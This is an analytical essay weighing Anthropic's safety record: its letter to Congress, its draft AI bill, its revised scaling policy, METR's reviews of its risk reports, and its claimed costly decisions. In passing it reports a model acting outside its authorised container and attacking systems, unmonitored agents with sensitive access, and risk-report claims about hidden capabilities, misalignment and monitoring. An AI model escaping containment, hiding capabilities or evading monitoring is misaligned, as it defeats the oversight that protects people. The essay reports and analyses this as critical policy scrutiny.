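In Mowshowitz's summary of the post, Amodei's words "I take responsibility" cover items 7 to 9 of Calvin's list: the letter, the comment and the draft. Constantin used the words as a headline, where they could seem to cover the whole list or even Anthropic's whole safety record. Amodei agreed that the three items "could have been handled better". He used the stronger word "mistakes" at the end of the post's first paragraph, but didn't apply it to any particular example.

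"Handled better" is vague because it covers both doing the wrong thing and doing the right thing clumsily, and the three items differ in this respect.

The letter seems to have been an error of judgement. Calvin was probably referring to Anthropic's reply of 24 August to Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who had asked about several cybersecurity incidents disclosed in July. Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September that the reply was "insufficient". Anthropic had not released the logs he wanted or fully answered most of his questions. His main concern was that it had not addressed how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, the closed-off computing environment meant to confine it.

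In the passage Calvin quoted, Anthropic told Congress that the hacking was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that Claude had misaligned goals. A misconfiguration can explain how Claude reached systems it should not have been able to reach. It might also explain why Claude attacked them, for example if it led Claude to treat real systems as part of an exercise, but outsiders would need the logs to judge. If this was the letter Calvin meant, Anthropic gave Congress a reassuring conclusion and withheld evidence Congress could have used to check it.

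Anthropic had already corrected the statement by the time of this admission, but the correction doesn't answer Casar's question about the container.

The comment about second place, which followed a White House accord on AI, looks more like an error of communication. Taken literally, it gives every lab a safety reason to overtake every other lab. But Amodei's concession did not cover the idea behind the comment. In the same post he wrote that the forces driving the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company practising them is at the frontier. This claim is milder, since several companies can be at the frontier at once and a company slightly behind could still do some good, but it has much the same implications for what Anthropic should do next.

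It is less clear what Amodei was conceding about the draft. Calvin had objected that it would override state law and set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model. Amodei might have agreed with either objection, or only that his staff should not have sent the text to Congress in that form. Three days earlier, Cimino had offered new wording on preemption, but on blocking models he said only that Anthropic looked forward to "continuing the dialogue".

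### How many mistakes are too many?

Amodei also seems to have thought that three such lapses in a year were not obviously a bad record. Mowshowitz reads him as arguing that the right error rate is not zero, which is sound as a general rule. A company would probably have to tell Congress very little to avoid ever making a mistake, and Anthropic publishes more about its models' faults than it is required to.

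The rule fits some errors better than others, though. A clumsy remark does little harm and a company can withdraw it the same afternoon, but a law may last for decades. The acceptable error rate should be much lower for legislation that would determine when the government can stop a dangerous model than for comments to the press.

All three errors also favoured Anthropic: the letter played down its model's behaviour, the comment justified its ambition, and the draft limited the government's power over it. If these were random slips, one would expect some to have gone against the company, such as a draft with a threshold low enough to alarm its own lawyers.

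This is suggestive, but the sample is poor. Calvin was compiling a case against the company and had no reason to include mistakes that hurt it. Learning whether Anthropic's errors tend to favor the company would require collecting them without regard to whom they helped. Neither Calvin's nine items nor the nine costly decisions Amodei chose in reply were collected that way.

### The December admission

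Nearly seven weeks later, on Monday 7 December, Amodei wrote about the draft again. His October admission had covered three items, and he had explained little about how the draft had gone wrong. In the new post, EconoTimes reported, he explained that his team had written a complete document when its task was smaller, and that he had not read it. He also described his earlier work on AI laws, including a substitute for SB 1047.

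The one fault Amodei named in the text was that its preemption language was too broad. In October, Cimino had called the same language "not precise enough", which could mean that it overrode too much state law or too little. By calling it too broad, Amodei admitted that the error favoured federal power over the states, as the critics had said all along.

The rest of the December admission was about execution. In Amodei's account, Anthropic's position on regulation had been right throughout and had not changed, but the team had put it badly into legal language. This is plausible for preemption, since the June framework had asked for something narrower. It explains the rest of Calvin's ninth item less well. EconoTimes' report of the admission mentions neither the imminence condition nor the instruction that judges should not defer to Commerce, and neither can be explained by the team writing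 too much, since a shorter document could have contained both.

Amodei's account of the task also doesn't quite match Cimino's. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to know what the framework "could look like in bill form". If so, it was reasonable to give them a complete text. Perhaps Amodei had expected his staff to offer only a few model clauses and nobody made that limit clear, which would be a failure of management as much as of drafting.

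Amodei showed poor judgement in leaving the draft to others without reading it, even if every later error was his team's. The head of a company this size can't read everything it sends to Congress, and chief executives usually leave 37 pages of statutory language to lawyers. But few documents can have deserved his time more than this one, which set out when the government could stop a frontier model, and he had written two essays on AI policy that year.

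Amodei's promise to lobby in person at both state and federal level fits this part of the problem, because he is less likely to be surprised by his company's requests if he helps present them. EconoTimes had reported a day earlier that he also suggested Anthropic could help lawmakers assess AI bills against a framework based on its stated principles. His presence does not by itself change what the company is requesting, and legislators would still need to see new wording on the power to block models.

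### How readers took it

Amodei was replying to a critic who had asked about Anthropic's character, on which several readers had already reached a view. Hashim had written that the draft read like "business interests winning out" over the company's professed concern for safety. He feared that it might close off stronger regulation when Congress was unusually open to it. Mowshowitz had said something similar about the court procedure. Both were accusing Anthropic of having the wrong priorities. Amodei relied on his list of costly decisions to answer that accusation, which admitting that Anthropic could have handled the draft better does not address.

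Mowshowitz nevertheless called it "amazingly great" that a chief executive had answered criticism directly, at length and with substance, and he wanted everyone to do more of this. A week earlier he had complained that Cimino did not understand, or would not acknowledge, the draft's central flaw. He praised Amodei mainly for engaging, and said he did not agree with everything in the post.

Mowshowitz's wider view of Anthropic helps explain why people could read the same concessions so differently. He thinks the company looks very good to anyone who believes that AI safety mainly needs care and excellent operations. Such a reader will see a badly judged letter, a careless remark and an overreaching draft as operational failures that the company has admitted and can fix. Mowshowitz suspects that the problems may go well beyond operations. For someone who shares his worry, the points Amodei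 defended matter more, because they concern how fast Anthropic is going and what would make it stop.

Some social media users were also suspicious of the December post, and asked whether Anthropic's approach to regulation would disadvantage open-source competitors, who publish their models for anyone to use. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier warned that safeguards for advanced systems could be a heavier burden for smaller companies and independent developers. Safety advocates, by contrast, thought the draft was too lenient on the big labs. A badly designed law could have both faults, but this draft probably would not have placed its heaviest burden on small developers, since its twice-yearly outside evaluations applied only to companies that met the $500 million revenue test.

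## Did Anthropic weaken its own safety policy?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's promise to slow down or stop, and took on new duties to publish its own risk assessments. Dropping the promise was the fifth item on Calvin's list, but Amodei did not count it among the mistakes. His defence depends largely on how useful the assessments have been.

### The promise of 2023

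Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023, when its models could do little more than chat. It wanted to prepare for dangers that no model yet posed, so it wrote the policy as if-then rules. As Anthropic (2026) explained, a model that passed a set capability threshold, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon, would need stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of its weights. The company defined the first sets of safeguards in detail but left those for models several generations away mostly undefined.

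In the original text, which PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its ability to protect them. For example, if tests showed that a model in training was about to pass the biology threshold, but the security work needed another six months, Anthropic would have had to pause training for six months, even if its competitors kept going.

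A rule like this can change behaviour without ever being triggered, because staff who want to avoid a six-month halt have a reason to start the security work early. Anthropic believes this happened. To comply with its policy, it built increasingly accurate filters for dangerous chemical and biological content. It activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025, and its practice in unclear cases was to activate them without waiting for proof that a model had passed the threshold.

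Anthropic had already loosened the policy a little by then. In its published version log, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version allowed six months between rounds. In May 2025, the month the stricter safeguards took effect, Anthropic narrowed their security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic disclosed both changes, and less hurried tests may well be better. Still, each change relaxed a rule that the company had just broken or would soon have to meet.

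### What version 3 removed and added

By early 2026 Anthropic could no longer easily tell whether its models had passed the threshold in its safety policy for automating AI research. For any model that did, the policy required a written case identifying the main risks from misalignment and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that possibility was "becoming increasingly difficult", and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

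Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved vague. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer call the risk low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels alone. The research institute RAND had written that security strong enough to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem when it could have defined the later levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them.

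Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a summary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic moved RAND's second-highest security level to its recommendations for the industry and dropped the pause commitment, but did not lower any protection it already had. Firstpost reported that the company confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause".

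In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Any company is free to decide whether to pause, and the 2023 promise was meant to give up some of that freedom. If the safeguard missing in the six-month example is now only on the industry list, Anthropic can keep training and describe the gap in its next report.

The new policy also added three things:

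- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an overall assessment of the risk from its models, explaining how their abilities, the ways they might cause harm and the safeguards fit together.
- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** This is a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One was to build an internal method of getting past its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.
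- **External review.** In certain circumstances, experts without major conflicts of interest must examine a Risk Report with few or no redactions and publish their findings. In February none of Anthropic's models yet required this.

Version 3.2 strengthened the third addition by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's board, ask for a review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 was in force during the October dispute and, according to Anthropic (2026), took effect on 8 July.

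### A promise its author could drop

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some went further and concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He adds in the second part that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. For example, someone might have taken a job at Anthropic because the company had said it would stop if it had to.

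A promise to pause becomes hard to keep when safeguards fall behind the models and competitors keep going, which is also when the promise is needed. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Competitors were always likely to do that, so if that was a good enough reason to drop the promise, it was never going to bind Anthropic in the situation it was written for.

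Anthropic's defenders reply that earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair point about whether Anthropic deceived anyone, but it doesn't make the old promise a stronger constraint. A company that intends to pause only if others do can write that condition into the rule so that nobody mistakes it for an unconditional one.

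The burden of proof has also shifted. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to stop unless its safeguards were ready. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A company could be deeply unsure about its safeguards for years without concluding that safe AI was impossible.

Amodei argues that transparency and outside review have proved more valuable than the commitments they replaced. His argument has considerable merit. A pause rule applies rarely, and only after Anthropic itself decides that a model has passed a threshold. Regular reports give outsiders something to examine even when the company sees no problem.

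The August 2026 Risk Report was more than a publicity exercise, because it disclosed problems that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, had obvious reasons to keep quiet. The 186-page report raised Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to catch chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including a production training run in which Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behaviour and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

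Anthropic could still choose to slow down after it ended the promise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that after the summer's incidents both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Anthropic voluntarily did something like what the old policy would have required, but only after its models had caused trouble.

Amodei's case is weak because Anthropic could have published risk reports and kept its promise to pause. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the misalignment risk from the company's models in October 2025, and Anthropic released it together with an independent review. The promise stayed in force for another four months. The value of openness is a reason to publish such reports, but not to drop the promise. To justify dropping it, Amodei needs the separate argument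 that a lab pausing alone would make the world less safe.

### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, independently reviewed the pilot report. It has since reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and the results are the best available evidence on whether outside scrutiny can substitute for the old promise.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of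 the model.

The October review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model would do serious harm while pursuing aims its developer never intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or veto publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

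The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument they were checking, which mainly concerned Mythos 5 and another model that the company called Model 2. Anthropic made eight claims, which can be grouped into three steps:

1. The models probably have no strong abilities that they are hiding.
2. They are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is harder to exclude, but the expected harm from it is low.
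3. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent it, though Anthropic was less sure of this for misalignment that was both hidden and pervasive.

An argument built like this can still hold if one step fails. Poor monitoring matters less if the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, and with excellent monitoring, Anthropic can tolerate some doubt about the models' goals.

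METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. But Jurkovic and colleagues based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods in use would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

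Anthropic gave a critical outsider its internal report and let the criticism appear in full, which supports Amodei on one important point. No one would have learned from the 2023 promise that the monitoring was weak. METR's work has also had practical effects. After its May review, and its March review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), METR expected Anthropic to revise the public versions.

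The findings support the critics. METR judged the risk low mainly because the models couldn't yet do enough damage, and Anthropic keeps making them more capable. Each new model weakens that reason unless the safeguards improve at least as fast. The judgement also applied to July's models, so it was three months old when METR published it.

A finding like METR's would also have very different consequences under the two versions of the policy. Under version 2.2, Anthropic needed a convincing case about misalignment for a model past the research threshold, and it had promised to pause if it could not meet the policy's requirements. Nothing in Anthropic's announcement of version 3 requires it to act on a critical review. Such a review may cause considerable embarrassment for a company that sells itself on safety, but Anthropic decides how much embarrassment to accept.

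One problem is that nobody yet knows how to make such a case well. Cotra points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful models might try to escape human control, and that developers may have trained their models to do well on the tests. Any company's report might therefore be "far from adequate". A regulator deciding whether to trust the models would have the same problem, and so would Anthropic if it ever had to decide whether to pause.

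In November METR published two more reviews, with much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic had explained in April that its threshold for automated research was a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

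On both monitoring and research speed, the public version was more reassuring than the private one. The public learned of the difference only because METR had read both, and much of the evidence remains secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a legitimate concern, but it means that competition, Anthropic's reason for giving up the promise to pause, also limits the transparency that Amodei offers in place of that promise.

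## Did Anthropic put safety before profit?

Amodei answered Calvin's complaints with nine decisions from the past year that he called "very costly to us commercially". Most probably did cost Anthropic something. But a company that cared only about profit might have made several of them too, and none required Anthropic to give up its place at the frontier.

### When a sacrifice is evidence

Economists use the term "costly signal" for an action whose cost reveals something about whoever takes it. A sacrifice is evidence that a company cares about safety only if a company interested solely in profit would probably not have made it. A large cost isn't enough, because profit-seeking companies often accept one to avoid a larger one. For example, a carmaker may spend a billion dollars recalling cars with faulty brakes because lawsuits over the crashes would cost more.

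Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere about safety or interested only in profit. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of profit-seeking ones would make a certain decision, seeing Anthropic make it raises the chance that it is sincere from 50% to about 53%. If 60% of sincere companies but only 5% of profit-seeking ones would make it, the chance rises to 92%. Nine separate decisions of the first kind would raise it only to 74%, so one sacrifice that few profit-seeking companies would make can be better evidence than many decisions that most of them would make.

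### The biological safeguards

When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology. A classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, sent them to a less capable model. According to Constantin, Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. No independent figure for the lost sales has appeared. But Anthropic conceded in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that two months after launch the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, which are large markets.

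The safeguards are strict because dangerous biology looks much like useful biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Someone planning an attack can describe the work just as a medical researcher would. The classifier can therefore only estimate how suspicious a request is, and Anthropic has to decide how suspicious it must be before blocking it.

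Suppose a million people ask Fable 5 about biology in a month, and 35 of them are dangerous. Anthropic might have to choose between two settings like these:

| | Moderate setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users blocked | 28 | 34 |
| Dangerous users missed | 7 | 1 |
| Harmless users blocked | 10,000 (1%) | 200,000 (20%) |

The strict setting catches six more dangerous users and blocks 190,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 32,000 for each extra dangerous user caught. About one in 5,900 of the people it blocks is dangerous. Harmless users so outnumber dangerous ones that even a modest error rate blocks many of them. Biologists suffer most from these mistakes, because a virologist is far more likely than a patient asking about a blood test to ask questions that resemble an attacker's.

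The strict setting could still be the right choice. If each missed user had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that killed ten million people, catching six more would save 600 lives on average. Most of the people wrongly blocked would still get an answer, but from a weaker model.

The figure of 35 comes from a real count. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that Anthropic had found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity over 30 days. Its case studies described working scientists who had got around its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. One wanted help with a grant application for work on how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic could not tell whether these people meant any harm. Blocking some worrying research was a real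 benefit, but Anthropic had not shown that it stopped an attack.

Anthropic retrained the classifier in August, which in its tests cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. With the same reduction, the strict setting in the example above would block about 30,000 harmless users instead of 200,000. A more accurate classifier can block fewer harmless users without missing more threats, and the company said it had checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or harmful ends).

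Turning biologists away for a while also had a commercial advantage, because it let Anthropic sell Fable 5 to everyone else sooner. Anthropic explained that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. A company interested only in profit might have done the same. OpenAI also restricts dual-use biology, and acknowledges on the page for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Anthropic's safeguards may be stricter, but strict safeguards don't set it apart from its main rival.

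A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic wanted to keep the most valuable biology for itself. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Anthropic had formed a research group in the spring of 2026 and built its own laboratory. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, the company described using Mythos and another model to design proteins while it was blocking life science research in its most capable model for customers.

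But Anthropic was also trying to win scientists as customers. In August it offered 10,000 of them free or discounted subscriptions, according to its *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026). It has since opened a verification programme that gives life science professionals access to Mythos with looser biological safeguards. A company trying to monopolise AI drug discovery would have little reason to do that.

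### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release one to the general public until June. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

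The partners gained a lot. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mythos also helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

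Repairs took longer. Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious bugs to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Many more fixes were probably coming, since the usual 90-day period for making them had only recently begun. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly because they could not keep up. A known bug is dangerous until someone fixes it, so the head start most helped companies with large security teams.

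On 2 June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations to the project, including providers of power, water and healthcare, and that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its safeguards. The safeguards may have been almost finished on 2 June, but the change was quick enough that it is reasonable to ask whether competition influenced the release date. The government's export restrictions took the model offline three days after its release, and Anthropic had restored access by early July, according to HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026).

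In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. By October, Constantin reported, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The first Glasswing partners therefore had about six months to prepare for that model. If Anthropic's lead over GLM-5.3 was about eight months, counting from February, the company kept Mythos off general sale for half of that time.

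The cost is hard to find in Anthropic's accounts. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. That implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, when most customers could use a Mythos-class model for only a few days. Revenue might have been higher with an earlier release, but nobody can measure the missed sales.

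Anthropic also had business reasons to wait. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called the decision unusual for a company reportedly preparing to sell shares, but thought it "could pay off in the long run". Anthropic got enormous publicity and closer relationships with some of the most important buyers of security software. It also avoided the risk of being blamed if criminals used Mythos to attack a hospital or a bank. A model this large may also have been expensive to offer to everyone at once.

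Still, many profit-seeking companies would have sold Mythos sooner with whatever safeguards they had. Anthropic kept it from nearly all its customers for at least two months after announcing it, whereas the biological safeguards affected mainly one group. The delay is therefore better evidence than those safeguards that safety influenced Anthropic's decisions.

### The other seven decisions

Some of the remaining decisions had a clear financial cost, while others carried mainly political risks. The February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon had the best-documented consequences. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes them, based on the company's stock market filing. In the table, "PRC" stands for the People's Republic of China.

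| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | Independent evidence of the cost | Safety benefit | Possible commercial motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political risk | Attacks by an adviser to President Trump | Labs must disclose risks and incidents | Makes rivals do what Anthropic already did |
| The June essay on blocking releases | Political risk | None specific to the essay | Builds support for a power to stop dangerous models | Influence over the rules |
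| The February 2026 dispute | Federal business and reputation | A federal ban and a supply chain designation | Limits use in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Reputation with staff and other customers |
| Supporting export controls on chips | Friction with suppliers | A public row with Nvidia's chief executive | May slow the spread of dangerous capabilities | Holds back Chinese competitors |
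| Refusing PRC-controlled customers | Several hundred million dollars in revenue | No independent figure | Makes it harder for China's military to use Claude | Makes it harder for competitors to copy Claude |
| Publishing risk reports | Embarrassment | Critical reviews and news coverage | Outsiders can check Anthropic's reasoning | Reputation for honesty |
| Public benefit fund | 5% of shares | About $48 billion at the last private valuation | Mostly indirect | Goodwill before the share sale |

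Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, five days before California's legislature passed it. Amodei wrote that the company had played a "key role" at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous, and that it had argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. Anthropic's endorsement partly supports this account, since it called for developers to give more detail about their tests and warned that the law's computing threshold might miss some powerful models. Anthropic also credited others, including the working group of academics and industry experts whose approach the bill followed.

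Anthropic did face political danger. In October 2025 Sacks, the Trump adviser, accused the company of using fear to get regulation that served its own interest, and held it mainly responsible for the wave of state AI bills. His accusation also supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic had influence, since Sacks had no wish to flatter it.

But SB 53 did not require Anthropic to change much. In its endorsement, the company argued that without a law, labs might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, while the bill would create "a level playing field". Suppose Anthropic spends $20 million a year on safety reports and a rival spends nothing. A law requiring both to publish such reports costs Anthropic little and takes away the rival's advantage. This motive doesn't make the law bad, since the public can benefit too, but it makes Anthropic's support weaker evidence that the company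 sacrificed profit for safety.

Amodei's June essay raises a similar doubt, because a company that helps to write the rules may benefit from them. In an August 2026 post, Amodei rejected the idea that regulation must concentrate power in a few companies, and noted that many people see regulation as a limit on corporate power. He has a point, particularly about a power to block models, which a government could use against Anthropic. But the October draft weakens the essay as evidence, because Anthropic risked little by supporting that power in principle when the bill it circulated would have made it so hard to use.

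The ban on Chinese-controlled customers had a more direct cost. Anthropic already didn't sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still use it through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country where it doesn't offer Claude. Amodei said in February 2026 that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. Anthropic's sales were running at about $5 billion a year when it announced the ban, so even $300 million would have been 6% of them.

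Anthropic also had a competitive reason for the ban, because Chinese AI companies could use Claude's answers to train their own models. It may have expected to lose some of these customers anyway. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes a warning in the company's stock market filing that future American rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China. But Anthropic gave up the revenue before any such rule required it to, so the ban is one of the better examples on Amodei's list.

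Anthropic's position on export controls is harder to judge. Amodei has quarreled publicly with the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that the whole industry needs (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI has stopped supporting the controls, while Anthropic still supports them. This suggests that supporting them was not the obvious choice for an American lab, though any lab that worries about Chinese competition has a reason to want them.

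*Risk reports and the prospectus.* How much Anthropic's risk publications count as evidence depends on whether it had to publish them. The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk had long carried few consequences for Anthropic and helped it stand out. The article contrasts this with the warnings in the prospectus, where a company can face legal liability for what it tells investors. But that liability also gives a profit-seeking company a reason to include frightening warnings, since investors could sue if it hid a known danger.

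The August Risk Report is better evidence, because Anthropic could probably have met its legal duties without admitting its failings in such detail. Anthropic deserves less credit, though still some, because METR found that the public report was more reassuring than the private one.

Anthropic announced its public benefit fund on 18 October, two days after Politico published the draft bill. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares if stockholders approve, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026) valued the first 5% at about $48 billion, which on paper makes it the most valuable item on Amodei's list.

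The fund is much weaker evidence than its size suggests, because Anthropic would wholly own it. Shares that a company gives to its own subsidiary cost the other stockholders nothing until the subsidiary sells them or gives them away. Anthropic chose this structure over a charity so that it could give in different ways. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Anthropic's main example of how the fund might be used was helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, which could do a lot of good but would not make its models safer.

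The announcement was also good publicity, since Anthropic's prospectus became public eight days later. Anthropic said that the new commitment and earlier pledges by its founders and staff would together devote roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). A stake of this size has a precedent, since OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI after the company restructured in 2025.

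### Can any decision have an ulterior motive?

Amodei expected people to look for hidden motives and said they could suggest one for each decision on his list. He is right that suggesting a motive proves very little. If Anthropic gave away all its revenue, someone could still say that it was buying a good reputation. Because people could accuse Anthropic of a hidden motive whatever it decided, the accusation doesn't help anyone tell whether the company is sincere.

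Anthropic's sacrifices are evidence of good motives only to the extent that a profit-seeking company would probably have acted differently, and other labs' behaviour gives some indication of that. OpenAI also restricts dual-use biology, so Anthropic's biological safeguards are weak evidence that its motives differ. Its refusal in the February dispute is stronger evidence, because accepting the government's terms would have spared it the ban. The Mythos delay and the ban on PRC-controlled customers also count in its favour, though less strongly.

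Mowshowitz agreed that the nine decisions had cost Anthropic a substantial amount, and he did not regard any of them as a nefarious scheme. He also thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, had forced Anthropic's decision. Those decisions may have been both costly and good for safety, but Anthropic had less choice about them.

It is also easier to show that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety than to show that it puts safety first. The company's charter doesn't require it to put safety first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the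 Associated Press, in a story republished by ABC News, that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

By that standard, Anthropic has passed some moderately expensive tests. It still became one of the world's most valuable companies despite the sacrifices, and Mowshowitz calculated from the filing that it had $131 billion on hand. He also thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Five days earlier, Amodei had told a safety advocate how much the company had sacrificed. Companies naturally stress different things to critics and investors, but investors will now have some say over what Anthropic can give up.

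### Costs to the public, and a gap in the list

Amodei acknowledged that restrictions on AI models have downsides for the public as well as for Anthropic. A laboratory that can't use Fable 5 for drug research may take longer to find a treatment, and the patients who need it lose more than Anthropic does. Small companies outside Project Glasswing had to defend themselves without Mythos while 50 selected organisations used it. The restrictions may still be justified, but Anthropic's lost sales don't by themselves show that a restriction is good for the public. Loosening its biological safeguards in August was good for Anthropic's business, and it was also good for the public if the new classifier works as well as the company says.

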